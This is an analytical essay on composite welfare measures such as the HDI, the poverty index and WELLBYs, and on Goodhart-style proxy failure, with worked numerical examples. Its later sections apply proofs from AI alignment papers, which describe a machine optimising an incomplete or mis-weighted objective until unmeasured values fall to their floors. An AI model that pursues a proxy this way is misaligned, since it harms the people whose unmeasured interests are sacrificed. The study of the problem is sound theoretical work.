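The best-known composite index of welfare is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. It covers life expectancy, schooling and income per head. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give the current formula, which first converts each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1. For life expectancy, 20 years counts as 0 and 85 years as 1. For income, the scale runs from $100 to $75,000 a year, adjusted for differences in prices. The income scale is logarithmic, so each doubling of income counts the same. The index is the geometric mean of the three results.

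For Benin in 2023, the sums are:

- **Health:** (60.8 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.628
- **Education:** children can expect 10.4 years of school and adults have had 3.2 on average, so (10.4/18 + 3.2/15) / 2 = 0.396
- **Income:** (ln 3,806 − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100) = 0.550, where ln is the natural logarithm
- **HDI:** ∛(0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550) = 0.515

Before 2010, UNDP took the plain average of the three, which would give Benin 0.525. The UN's *Technical note 1. Calculating the Human Development Index* says the 2010 change to the geometric mean answered one of the most serious criticisms of the index, that its dimensions were perfect substitutes. In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that produces the index, gave the example of a country that has just been through an HIV epidemic and ought to put more emphasis on health than before.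 Under the plain average, an extra year of life expectancy adds the same amount whether or not the epidemic happened, but under the geometric mean it adds more when health is poor.

The UN found that switching formulas lowered the scores, most of all in countries with uneven development, but had only a moderate effect on ranks. The switch had a much larger effect on how much extra income makes up for a lost year of life in the index.

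### What a year of life is worth in the index

Martin Ravallion calculated this exchange rate in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011). He defines it as the extra income needed to keep the index the same when life expectancy falls by one year.

We can derive the rate from the formula. A geometric mean stays constant when the percentage changes in its components cancel out. In the 2010 version, life expectancy was measured from 20 years and income from $163. An extra year of life raises the health component by a fraction 1/(L − 20) of itself, where L is life expectancy. An extra 1 per cent of income raises the income component by a fraction of about 0.01/ln(Y/163), where Y is income. One year of life is therefore worth this share of income:

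ln(Y/163) / (L − 20)

In the 2010 report, China had a life expectancy of 73.5 years and an income of $7,263. Under the formula, an extra year of life expectancy is worth 3.80/53.5, or 7.1 per cent of income, which is about $515. With a plain average and the same scales, whose upper limits were $108,211 and 83.2 years, it would be worth ln(108,211/163) / (83.2 − 20), or 10.3 per cent of income in every country. For China, that comes to about $750.

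Under the geometric mean, the share shrinks towards zero as income approaches the floor. The UN had chosen $163 because it was the lowest income any country had ever recorded, in Zimbabwe in 2008. Zimbabwe's income component was therefore close to zero, and a tiny amount of extra money raised it by a large percentage. Ravallion's results show how far this went:

| | Value of one extra year of life expectancy | Share of average income |
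|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | $0.51 | under 0.3% |
| Liberia | $5.51 | 1.7% |
| Richest countries | about $9,000 | about 10% |

Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, found that the new HDI valued a year of life over 17,000 times as highly in the richest country as in the poorest, although average income was only 460 times as high. Zimbabwe's HDI would go up if a policy raised income by 52 cents per person a year and cut life expectancy by a year. The switch to the geometric mean had lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of the 169 countries. But the new index valued an extra year of schooling at many times its economic return.

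Rodríguez replied that the HDI measures capabilities and was never meant to measure social welfare. A little more income greatly expands what people can do with their lives when they lack food and shelter, but adds almost nothing in a rich country. On his account, the 17,000-to-1 ratio reflects the shrinking usefulness of income and has no bearing on the intrinsic value of a life in either place.

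In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) answered that every composite index has trade-offs and that its users need to know them. He also found the defence inconsistent, because UNDP had itself changed the formula over a trade-off when it disliked how freely one dimension could substitute for another. The shrinking usefulness of extra income can't explain the whole result either, because the old formula already used the logarithm of income. Ravallion's argument is the stronger one, because even if the trade-off is read as a claim about capabilities, it is hard to believe that 51 cents a year expands what people can do as much as an extra year of life.

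Finding a better formula is harder. Ravallion proposed an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which also makes the dimensions imperfect substitutes. Eduardo Zambrano's *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that the Chakravarty indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but less sensible rankings. Zambrano traces each fault to particular assumptions and shows how to build an index that has neither fault.

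UNDP has kept the geometric mean but lowered the income floor to $100, which moves the poorest countries' income scores further from zero. By the same derivation, a year of life in Benin is now worth 8.9 per cent of income, or about $340. Income above the $75,000 ceiling adds nothing to a country's score, so in the nine countries above it in 2023, no rise in income could make up for any loss of life expectancy.

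### The case for composite indices

Ravallion also questioned whether anyone should build such indices. This time he was criticising the Multidimensional Poverty Index, introduced by UNDP in 2010 and based on a method by Sabina Alkire and James Foster. According to Devex's *Debate Brews Over New Poverty Index*, he accepted that income alone gives an incomplete picture of poverty, but asked why the other dimensions should be added into one number when researchers could look for the best data on each. Alkire answered that users can break the index down to see in what ways people are poor.

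The original index had ten indicators in three equally weighted dimensions, and a household could score up to 10 points of deprivation. A household got 1.67 points if nobody in it had completed five years of school, and another 1.67 if any member was malnourished. People counted as poor if their household had 3 points or more. The index is the share of people who are poor, multiplied by poor people's average score as a fraction of 10.

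The method captures how far deprivations overlap in the same households, which separate averages miss. For example, two villages of equal-sized households might each have one household without schooling and one with a malnourished member. In the first village these are different households, each with 1.67 points, so neither counts as poor. In the second they are the same household, which has 3.33 points and counts as poor. A dashboard would show identical figures for the two villages.

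Alkire and Foster's *Understandings and Misunderstandings* begins with Sen's remark that "measurement has to be integrated with evaluation". On this view, someone has to judge how much each deprivation matters, and an index makes that judgement explicit. This is a good answer to the objection that composite indices discard information, provided the publisher releases the components, but it doesn't justify any particular set of weights. The argument about overlapping disadvantages doesn't support the HDI either, because the HDI uses national averages. UNDP acknowledges that even the inequality-adjusted version misses these overlaps, because capturing them would require all the data on each person to come from one survey.

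UNDP's figures show why one index may not be enough. WAM's *Global human development progress slows to lowest level since COVID-19* (2026) reports that the global HDI rose by 0.001 in 2025, while the number of people in multidimensional poverty rose for the first time since measurement began in 2010. The same Human Development Report introduced a Nature Relationship Index, which covers access to nature, respect for it and its protection. Oxford University's *Global 'Human-Nature' Index Launched* says the researchers who proposed the index wanted it to "sit alongside" the HDI. Averaging the two indices would have hidden the fact that countries at the bottom and top of the human development scale had almost the same average score on the nature index, 0.62 and 0.61 respectively.

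### Measuring everything in one unit

An evaluator can convert every dimension into a familiar unit, usually money, instead of choosing weights directly. Suppose a point of income is worth $1,000 a year, and people would pay $1,500 for a point of health and $500 for a point of company. A is then worth $16,500, B $15,000 and C $17,000, so C ranks first. The weights come from what people would pay, but rich people can pay more than poor people for the same relief from pain. The health of the rich therefore counts for more unless the evaluator corrects for this.

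Equivalent income, an approach associated with the economist Marc Fleurbaey, is meant to respect people's own priorities without this bias. The evaluator picks a reference level, such as good health, for every dimension except income. A person's equivalent income is the income at which they would find life at those reference levels exactly as good as their actual life.

Suppose Rosa and Karim both live under policy B, with a score of 5 in each dimension. Rosa ranks lives by multiplying income, health and company. Karim cares more about health, so he multiplies by health twice. If the reference levels are 8 for health and 5 for company, Rosa's equivalent income is 125/(8 × 5), or about 3.1, and Karim's is 625/(8 × 8 × 5), or about 2.0. Karim counts as worse off because the same mediocre health bothers him more. But if the reference level for health is 5, both have an equivalent income of 5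 and count as equally well off. The evaluator's choice of reference level therefore affects who counts as disadvantaged, even though the trade-offs within each life come from people's own preferences.

The method also requires people to have definite preferences. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2012) found that when preferences have gaps, as they do when someone's choices are inconsistent, only some people's situations can be compared. The method can therefore lead back to a partial ordering.

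A third possible unit is the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY. The behavioural scientist Paul Dolan proposed it for judging policies during the COVID-19 pandemic, when he thought the British government was paying too much attention to short-term deaths and too little to mental health and the prospects of the young. *Weighing the Costs and Benefits of Public Policy* (Thoma, 2021) describes how the evaluator counts the years of life that a policy adds or removes and weights each by how good people report their experiences to be. Health economists use quality-adjusted life years similarly, but those cover only health and usually depend on people's judgements about imagined illnesses. Dolan would also give extra weight to gains for the people who are worst off.

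If surveys showed that a point of income or health adds 0.1 WELLBYs per person a year and a point of company adds 0.2, then A and C would each produce 1.9 and B would produce 2.0. B would rank first, although C ranked first when the benefits were measured in money. These weights are estimates that researchers can check against data, which makes them better than weights that a committee picked, but using them requires first deciding that reported experience is what matters.

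### One number or several?

The main argument for a single number is that governments make trade-offs even when they don't state them. A minister who picks A over B has decided that four points of income are worth more than one point of health and two of company. If the weights are unstated, ministries may use inconsistent ones. If the transport ministry gives up six points of income to gain one of health, and the energy ministry gives up one point of health to gain two of income, the country has lost four points of income and gained no health. Published weights would have made the mistake easy to see. They would also make it harder for a government to excuse a bad result by pointing to whichever indicator went up.

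The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that using a single metric settles contested moral questions out of public view. Choosing WELLBYs means taking a side on whether welfare consists of good experiences. Giving extra weight to the worst off doesn't satisfy every egalitarian, because the weighting applies only to the distribution of WELLBYs. Some egalitarians care about the distribution of resources or opportunities, and others care about whether people can deal with each other as equals.

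Thoma also shows that equity-weighted WELLBYs can hide a disagreement about risk between evaluators who both use them. In a population of ten million, one policy might expose everybody to a 0.002 per cent risk of losing 30 WELLBYs, so about 200 people would suffer the loss. Another might expose each of a thousand people of average welfare to a 10 per cent risk of the same loss, so about 100 would suffer it. Many people would think it fairer to spread the risk, even though that harms twice as many. An evaluator who applies the equity weights to each person's expected welfare can agree with them, but one who applies the weights to the final outcomes will prefer to concentrate the risk.

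Thoma worries that such choices reach ministers as a recommendation backed by the authority of science, which is hard for an elected official to reject. She concedes that decision-makers eventually have to make trade-offs, and that Dolan himself doesn't insist on basing the final decision on a single metric. Social scientists could ask the public to decide every value judgement in the metric, but this would be a large undertaking and might not produce anything like a WELLBY. There is some evidence that many people won't trade a very large burden on one person against any number of small burdens on others, which conflicts with adding up burdens across people. Alternatively, researchers could present their preferred metric as one of several and state its assumptions.

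The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. The need for consistent trade-offs is a reason for ministers to state their weights, but not for experts to choose them. An evaluator can give ministers the full table and show which weights favour which policy. The ministers then choose their weights, publish them and answer for them. This seems a better way to make decisions than using a single official metric. But it does less to draw public attention away from national income, which was Haq's purpose, and even a crude index may be worth having for that.

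### When a badly weighted score becomes a target

Wrong weights do more damage when a government tries to raise the score than when it only monitors it. Daniel Benjamin, Kristen Cooper, Ori Heffetz and Miles Kimball argued this about proposals to make life satisfaction the goal of government. They wrote that even if life satisfaction is a good proxy for welfare now, it will stop being one once governments target it if it weights the dimensions differently from people's own preferences. They cut the passage from a joint paper, and Kimball published it on his blog in *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law*.

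Suppose, in the example of the three policies, that people's preferences match the plain average, while the official score puts half the weight on health. Nobody notices the difference as long as the dimensions rise together. If a country moves from 4 to 5 on every dimension, the score and welfare both rise by one point. But a government that targets the score will choose C, which scores 5.75, over A, which scores 5, even though A is worth 5.33 by people's own preferences and C is worth 5. If the government later finds a policy that yields 1 for income, 10 for health and 3 for company, the score rises to 6 and welfare falls to 4.67. This is proxy failure, even though the score includes every dimension that matters and nobody has manipulated the data.

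Benjamin, Cooper, Heffetz and Kimball cite some evidence that life satisfaction has the wrong weights. In a 2012 study of hypothetical choices, people were more likely to choose an option with a higher income than to expect it to make them happier or more satisfied. This suggests that survey answers give too little weight to what money buys. They add that if the answers also underweight the future and the welfare of foreigners, a government that maximised life satisfaction might spend too little on education and foreign aid. They argue that we can be sure a target won't backfire only if we know it can never rise while welfare falls. A weighted average meets this condition only if its weights are correct or the policies that would exploit the error happen to be unavailable.

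A hedonist could reply that the people in the study were wrong about what would be good for them, and that the survey answers give better weights. The economists' argument does assume that preferences are the right standard. But if the hedonist is right, an index built from people's preferences has the wrong weights and would fail as a target for the same reason.

The error can also be hard to see before anyone acts on it. The HDI's change of formula in 2010 moved countries only moderately in the rankings, so a reader of the tables had little reason to notice that it had lowered the value of a year of life in very poor countries. But a finance ministry in one of those countries that was trying to raise its HDI would have had good reason to neglect its hospitals.

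## What happens to the other dimensions when resources are limited

A government cannot spend the same money on both roads and hospitals. Land and working time are limited too, so anyone who keeps raising one dimension eventually has to take something from another. A government that follows a badly weighted score will sometimes give up too much of one dimension for a gain in another. If the score leaves a dimension out altogether, the government treats losses in that dimension as if they didn't matter.

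*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) works out where such trades end when a designer cares about many things but gives a powerful machine a goal that covers only some of them. The same mathematics applies to a ministry with a target.

### The model

A state of society is a list of numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each of L dimensions. Higher numbers are better. The model adds four things to this list:

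- Welfare, U(s), goes up whenever one dimension goes up and the others stay the same.
- The resource limit determines which states society can afford. A function C(s) gives the cost of each state relative to the available resources, and a state is affordable only if C(s) ≤ 0. Cost also goes up with every dimension.
- Each dimension has a floor, bᵢ, which is the lowest value it can take.
- The proxy depends on only J of the L dimensions, where J is smaller than L, and goes up with each of those J.

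Welfare, resource use and the proxy all change continuously. The optimiser starts from a state within the resource limit and moves through other such states until the proxy is as high as the limit allows. The model doesn't otherwise restrict the route, so the optimiser may use up idle resources before it cuts any dimension, or start cutting at once.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer builds a proxy from revenue and quality. In their computed results, the sum of the four dimensions rose at first, levelled off and then dropped. It ended below its starting level whichever two dimensions they put in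 the proxy.

### Why unmeasured dimensions fall to their floors

The first theorem in the paper is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every unmeasured dimension is at its floor there. The proof is short. Take a government whose target is national income, with health as one of the unmeasured dimensions:

1. Suppose the government has reached the highest income it can afford, and health is still above its floor.
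2. The government could cut health slightly. Cost goes up with every dimension, so the cut would free some resources.
3. It could spend those resources on income. Cost has no jumps, so at least a tiny increase in income would be affordable.
4. The proxy would then be higher than before, because it depends on income and not on health.

The government therefore had not reached the highest income its resources allowed, which contradicts the first step. So health must be at its floor, and the same argument applies to every other unmeasured dimension.

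The government in this argument has no reason to leave resources in health while they could add anything to income. The proof doesn't involve welfare, so the result holds even if health matters more than everything else. For the same reason, the theorem alone doesn't show that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that it might be the best state available, if the unmeasured dimensions are worth very little compared with the resources they use.

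Sven Neth notes in *Against Proxy Optimization* (*Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*) that the proof also covers a proxy that isn't part of welfare. Suppose a school's only goal is for its pupils to learn, and it targets test scores because scores and learning have gone together in the past. If teaching for the test and teaching for understanding compete for the same hours, the highest scores come with the least learning. Neth thinks this helps explain why a correlation disappears once someone optimises one of the two variables.

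### An example with four dimensions

We can follow the whole process with invented numbers and the resource limit from the website example. The dimensions are income, health, company and environment. Welfare is the sum of their four values. No value can fall below 0, and the squares of the values can add up to at most 100. Society starts with 4 in each dimension, so welfare is 16. The squares add up to 64, which leaves 36 units of resources unused.

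A government now raises income alone. It can use the idle resources, without lowering any other dimension, until income reaches √52, or about 7.2. After that, it cuts the other three dimensions equally to raise income further.

| Income | Each of the other three | Welfare | Total loss in the other three per extra unit of income, at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| 7.2 | 4 | 19.2 | 1.8 |
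| 9 | 2.5 | 16.5 | 3.6 |
| 9.5 | 1.8 | 14.9 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | no further rise possible |

Welfare rises by 3.2 points while the idle resources last, then falls, dropping below its starting level when income passes about 9.2. It falls more as income rises from 9.5 to 10 (4.9 points) than from 7.2 to 9.5 (4.3 points). The largest loss comes in the last step, from 9.9 to 10, which lowers welfare by 2.3 points.

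This happens because resource use depends on the sum of the squares of the dimensions. When income is already high, a small increase takes a lot of resources, since going from 9 to 10 adds 19 to the sum while going from 0 to 1 adds only 1. When health is already low, cutting it frees very little. The government therefore has to cut more and more from the other dimensions to free the resources for each small increase in income. The figures in the last column are income divided by the level of each of the other dimensions, and this ratio grows without limit as those levels approach 0.

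Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a dimension as the welfare that one more unit of resources would add if it went to that dimension. It is (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ), which here equals 1/(2sᵢ). When income is 9.5, putting another unit of resources into income adds about 0.05 to welfare, but taking that unit from health reduces welfare by about 0.28. Maximising welfare would therefore mean moving resources from income to health, but the government does the opposite because its target doesn't include health.

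Some cuts to the other dimensions can raise welfare, however. Suppose society had started with no idle resources, an income of 2 and about 5.7 in each of the other three dimensions, for a welfare of 19. Raising income to 5 would lower the other three to 5 as well, and welfare would rise to 20. A society whose income is low relative to the other dimensions can therefore gain by trading some of them for income. Welfare falls if the government keeps raising income past the point of balance, and it can't identify that point from a target that contains only income.

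The numbers in the middle of the table depend on the assumption that the government cuts the other three dimensions equally. If it abandoned the environment first and protected health for as long as possible, those numbers would change, but welfare would still end at 10.

### Measuring more of the dimensions

Adding dimensions to the proxy improves the final state. If the proxy is the plain sum of the dimensions it covers, the government divides all the resources equally among those dimensions and leaves the other dimensions at 0.

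| Dimensions in the proxy | Level of each | Level of the others | Final welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 5 | none left out | 20 |

With one or two dimensions in the proxy, society ends up worse off than at the start, when welfare was 16. With three, it ends up better off, even though the fourth dimension has fallen to 0. This qualifies the first theorem, because whether driving a dimension to its floor is disastrous depends on what society gets in exchange and how bad the floor is.

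Covering every dimension isn't enough if the weights are wrong, as in the earlier example of a score that overweights health. Neth noted that the model leaves out proxies with the right dimensions but the wrong formula. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with everything that matters but trade the dimensions off at different rates from welfare. Its theorem concerns the frontier, the set of states where no dimension can go up unless another goes down. For any level of welfare η, optimising a proxy of this kind can bring welfare to η or below exactly when some state on the frontier has welfare at or below η.

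In the four-dimension example, the state with income at 10 and everything else at 0 is on the frontier, so a proxy can rise with all four dimensions and still be highest there. One such proxy is the square of income plus half the sum of the squares of the other three. When society uses all its resources, the four squares add up to 100, so this proxy equals 50 plus half the square of income. It is therefore highest when income is 10 and the other dimensions are 0.

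Milder weighting errors can also outweigh the benefit of including every dimension. If the proxy is a weighted sum that counts income five times as heavily as each of the other dimensions, the final state has an income of 9.4 and 1.9 in each other dimension. Welfare is then 15.1, which is below both its starting level and the 17.3 the government would get by leaving out one dimension and weighting the other three correctly. An evaluator who can make only one improvement to an index should not assume that adding a missing dimension is better than correcting the weights.

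Cross and colleagues illustrate the result with a restaurant run by a machine whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. Some proxies that rise with both still lead it to serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction entirely. The theorem shows that such proxies exist but, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge, not how likely anyone is to end up with one. A complete proxy still has the advantage that, whatever its weights, the final state is on the frontier, so the optimiser hasn't wasted anything.

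### When welfare can fall without limit

Because the floors in the example are at 0, a government that targets income can't push welfare below 10. The main theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* gives a condition under which fully optimising any incomplete proxy can push welfare below any given level if the floor under an unmeasured dimension is low enough.

The condition concerns the set of states that society can afford and that have a welfare of at least u:

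{s ∈ ℝᴸ : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

This set has to be compact for every number u, meaning that it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. So anyone who keeps changing society in one direction must eventually reach states that are either unaffordable or worse than u. The definition ignores the floors, so a dimension may be as low as one likes.

Two conditions are equivalent by the theorem. The first is that the set is compact for every u. The second is that for every u, every incomplete proxy and every unmeasured dimension k, there is a number B such that if the floor b_k is below B, full optimisation brings welfare to u or below.

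The proof that compactness leads to this result resembles the earlier one. Call a state decent if it is affordable, respects the floors and has a welfare of at least u. If there are any decent states, compactness guarantees that one of them has the highest proxy score. If the floor under health is low enough, the government can start from that state, cut health a little and spend the resources on income. The new state has a higher proxy score than any decent state, so it cannot be decent. A government that keeps raising the proxy therefore ends up with a higher score than any decent state, which means welfare is below u.

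The four-dimension example can't illustrate this, because the square of a negative number is positive, so letting health fall below 0 would use up resources instead of freeing them. Neth's two-dimension case works better. Its dimensions are happiness, x, and beauty, y. Welfare is x + y, a state is affordable if 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20, and the proxy is happiness alone. Here are the final states for different floors under beauty:

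| Floor under beauty | Final happiness | Final welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Happiness can never exceed 4.33, however much beauty society gives up. When the floor on beauty drops from −10 to −100, society loses 90 units of beauty and gains less than one ten-thousandth of a unit of happiness. The government still makes this trade because it raises the proxy.

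Compactness fails when a trade stays worthwhile however much has already been exchanged. In Neth's example, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, welfare is x + 2y, and y is the proxy. A unit of y uses the same amount of resources as a unit of x but adds twice as much welfare, so society gains from every exchange of x for y. The government is therefore right to put as much as it can into y, and targeting y does no harm, wherever the floors are set.

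Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list sufficient conditions for the set to be compact. The sensitivity of each dimension must never rise as that dimension grows, and must shrink towards zero. Welfare and cost must each be a sum of separate contributions from the dimensions, and each further unit of any dimension must cost at least some fixed minimum. The first condition is what economists call diminishing returns. It holds in two common situations, when people care less about each further unit of a good and when each further unit is harder to produce.

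### Two objections to compactness

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining proxy failure. His first objection is that it is too weak, because the theorem shows only that optimisation would do harm if the floors were low, which they may not be. In his two-dimension case with both floors at 0, optimising the proxy always leads to a happiness of 4.25 and no beauty. Welfare therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 if society starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2). The set is compact in both cases, so compactness doesn't distinguish harmful optimisation from beneficial optimisation.

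The second society started with so many idle resources that it ends up slightly better off even after giving up all its beauty. In the four-dimension example, an income target would similarly raise the welfare of a society with 2 in each dimension from 8 to 10. This gives some support to the view that very poor countries can reasonably concentrate on growth, although such a country would do much better with a more complete target.

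He also objects that compactness is too strong, because it excludes every welfare function with a lowest possible value. If welfare cannot fall below 0, the set for u = 0 contains every feasible state, including those where beauty is at minus a million, so it is unbounded and therefore not compact. But optimising a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth demonstrates this by replacing x + y with 1 / (1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. Both formulas rank all states in the same order. A government that starts at (3, 3) and targets happiness still lowers welfare, from 0.998 to 0.986. But the set was compact under the old formula and isn't under the new one. Since the choice of formula doesn't affect which states are better, the explanation of proxy failure shouldn't depend on it.

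Both of Neth's objections succeed when the question is whether a target will make society worse off than it is now, which is what an evaluator usually wants to know. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell could fairly defend their theorem by answering that it is about welfare falling without limit, which is impossible if welfare has a lowest value.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two other conditions and combines each with the first theorem, which he accepts. The weaker one, Minimal Balance, holds if every state with the highest welfare that the available resources allow has at least one unmeasured dimension above its floor. Since full optimisation brings all the unmeasured dimensions to their floors, it cannot lead to such a state when this condition holds.

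In the two-dimension case, the best state has about 3.32 of each good and a welfare of 6.64, so Minimal Balance holds. It would fail if beauty took so many resources to produce, and people cared so little about it, that the best society had none. Neth supports the condition by comparing the dimensions to people bargaining over a fixed budget. The proxy represents only some of them, and a fair settlement would presumably leave something for at least one of the others. This comparison makes the condition plausible for dimensions such as health, but is less convincing for one minor dimension among many.

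Under Minimal Balance, optimising the proxy can still leave society better off than it started, as it does from (2, 2), even though society misses the best state. Neth therefore adds a stronger condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some unmeasured dimension starts above its floor and every state reachable with the available resources that has this dimension at its floor is worse than the start. Full optimisation leads to such a state, so it must leave society worse off when the condition holds. The condition holds from (3, 3), because a society without beauty can reach a welfare of at most 4.25, but it fails from (2, 2).

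Neth gives the example of a university department that rewards staff for the number of papers they publish. The department might gain from publishing many more papers, even if each is slightly less significant. But if it publishes version after version of a single trivial paper, no number of them will make up for the research it has stopped doing. If that is right, Actual Balance holds for the significance of papers.

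The two conditions also require less knowledge than compactness does. Compactness depends on how large the differences in welfare are, as the example with the two formulas shows. Actual Balance requires knowing only which states are better than which, and Neth notes that this order can be incomplete, so an evaluator with only a partial ordering of policies may still be able to apply it. Minimal Balance requires knowing only which states are best.

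Actual Balance is a claim about the world as it is now, so each case needs its own evidence. Neth appeals to the idea that present arrangements often exist for a reason, even if nobody can say what it is, and that we shouldn't change them radically while we can't measure everything that matters. This seems reasonable for a country where people are fairly healthy and have friends and clean air. The argument is much weaker where an unmeasured dimension is already near its lowest possible level, since it can't get much worse.

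### Testing Actual Balance on four dimensions

Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. In the four-dimension example, an income target does serious harm, lowering welfare from 16 to 10, even though the condition does not hold. Health starts at 4, above its floor, so the condition requires every affordable state without health to be worse than the start. But a society with no health could have 5.77 in each of the other dimensions, which gives a welfare of 17.3. Actual Balance therefore fails for health, and it fails for company and the environment in the same way.

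This test misses the harm because it considers the loss of only one unmeasured dimension at a time. Society could do without health if it had plenty of company and a good environment, but a government that targets income destroys all three. A better test is whether the starting state is better than every state that resources allow in which all the unmeasured dimensions are at their floors. When only income is in the proxy, such states have a welfare of at most 10, so the test correctly predicts harm. With two dimensions in the proxy, the maximum is 14.1, and the test again predicts harm. With three, the maximum is 17.3, and the test correctly does not predict harm.

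The revised test is also sufficient in general, by the same argument from the first theorem. Neth informally describes the condition as one where minimising all the features left out of the proxy would make things worse, which is closer to the revised test than to his own definition. The revised test can still miss harm when the proxy includes several dimensions but gives them the wrong weights. For example, a proxy that covers income, health and company but greatly overweights income could lead to a state much worse than the 17.3 that was available.

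The result also depends on how far one dimension can make up for another. Suppose welfare is the geometric mean of the four dimensions instead of their sum. The starting value is then 4, and any state with no health has a welfare of 0. Actual Balance now holds for health, and a government that measures only the other three dimensions will still ruin society if it optimises fully. Leaving out one dimension in four is therefore tolerable under the sum but not under the geometric mean. To decide whether an omission is tolerable, an evaluator should ask whether people could have a good life with almost none of what is missing. The answer is probably no for health and yes for, say, access to museums.

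### How much a proxy costs

Neth also defines two measures of the damage. Ideal proxy loss is the highest welfare that the resources allow minus the welfare that results from optimising the proxy. Actual proxy loss is the starting welfare minus that same result. In his two-dimension case, the ideal loss is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4, wherever society starts. The actual loss is 1.75 if society starts at (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, if it starts at (2, 2). Minimal Balance guarantees that the ideal loss is positive, and Actual Balance guarantees that the actual loss is positive.

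For the four-dimension example, starting from a welfare of 16, the figures are as follows:

| Dimensions in the proxy | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2.7 | −1.3 |
| 4 | 0 | −4 |

Measuring welfare fully takes money and effort, but it is better than optimising the proxy as long as that money and effort reduce welfare by less than the ideal loss. If the government already measures three of the dimensions, it should be willing to give up as much as 2.7 points of welfare to include the fourth. The more urgent question is whether to optimise the proxy at all. If the actual loss is positive, society would be better off if the government did nothing.

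Both measures require numerical values for welfare, not just a ranking, so they lose the advantage that the Balance conditions had over compactness. They also assume that only one state maximises the proxy. If several do, Neth suggests using the one with the lowest welfare, which gives the worst-case loss.

An evaluator rarely knows the ideal loss, since computing it requires the welfare function that the proxy replaces. Neth sees this as a dilemma for anyone who wants to make decisions by maximising something, including users of cost-benefit analysis. A function that covers everything that matters is too complicated to write down, but one simple enough to write down is open to proxy failure. This seems right about full optimisation, but many users of cost-benefit analysis only compare a handful of projects, which puts much less pressure on the proxy.

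### What the model leaves out

The theorems describe where optimisation ends but not how long it takes. In the four-dimension example, the government could push income to 92 per cent of its maximum before welfare fell below the starting level. A ministry with modest powers and a four-year term might never get that far. Neth accepts that long-run results have limited use, but thinks it would be foolish to count on being dead before the harm arrives. In Imbue's interview *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT* (2021), Hadfield-Menell suggested using proxies for "local directions of improvement" rather than to define what one wants in the long run. That would mean changing the proxy or stopping before the final state.

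The model has no uncertainty either. The government knows what every policy will do and measures its target without chance errors. Neth shows that one can add some uncertainty by treating each number as an expected value, such as the average health a policy would produce over its possible outcomes, and the theorems still hold. But this version ignores whether bad outcomes occur together. Two policies could have the same expected income and health, but many people would consider one of them worse if a recession and an epidemic always happened in the same year under that policy alone.

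A more serious omission is that some dimensions help one another. The philosophers Wolff and de-Shalit describe fertile functionings, which make other achievements easier, and corrosive disadvantages, which tend to spread from one part of life to others. Health is a good candidate for a fertile functioning, since sick people find it harder to work. The proof relies on the government always being able to raise income by cutting health, but this step can fail if income depends on health.

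Suppose, in the four-dimension example, that health must be at least half as high as income, because a less healthy workforce couldn't produce so much. The government that targets income then ends up with income at 8.9 and health at 4.5, which is higher than at the start. Company and the environment still go to 0, and welfare ends at 13.4 instead of 10. The link protects health only as far as income depends on it, and it doesn't protect dimensions that contribute nothing to income. A rich economy does need healthy and educated workers, as defenders of national income as a target often point out, but that doesn't protect people who are too old or too ill to work.

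The resource limit is also fixed, but a growing economy can expand it. Suppose higher income led to better technology, which raised the limit on the sum of squares from 100 to 256. Pursuing an income target would then end with income at 16 and nothing in the other dimensions. Welfare would return to its starting level, and any further growth would raise it above that. But under the new limit, society could instead have 8 in every dimension and a welfare of 32. Growth would have removed the actual proxy loss while raising the ideal loss from 10 to 16.

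## Why the gap widens as selection gets stronger

A metric can diverge from welfare even when nothing is scarce. Suppose a health ministry tries ten schemes in ten towns and adopts the one whose town scores best in a survey. Each score is the scheme's true effect on welfare plus an error, which might come from a small sample, a mild winter or a badly worded question. A scheme can score highest because of a large effect or a lucky error, and the winner probably had some of both.

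### Picking the best of many

Suppose the effects and errors are independent and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around the mean. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning scheme scores about 2.2. Because effects and errors spread equally widely, the effect makes up half of a high score on average, so the winning scheme's effect is about 1.1.

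If the ministry tries 1,000 schemes, the winner scores about 4.6 and is worth about 2.3. Both welfare and the gap between score and welfare have doubled. The ministry was right to try more schemes and adopt the winner, but it would be wrong to promise the public a welfare of 4.6.

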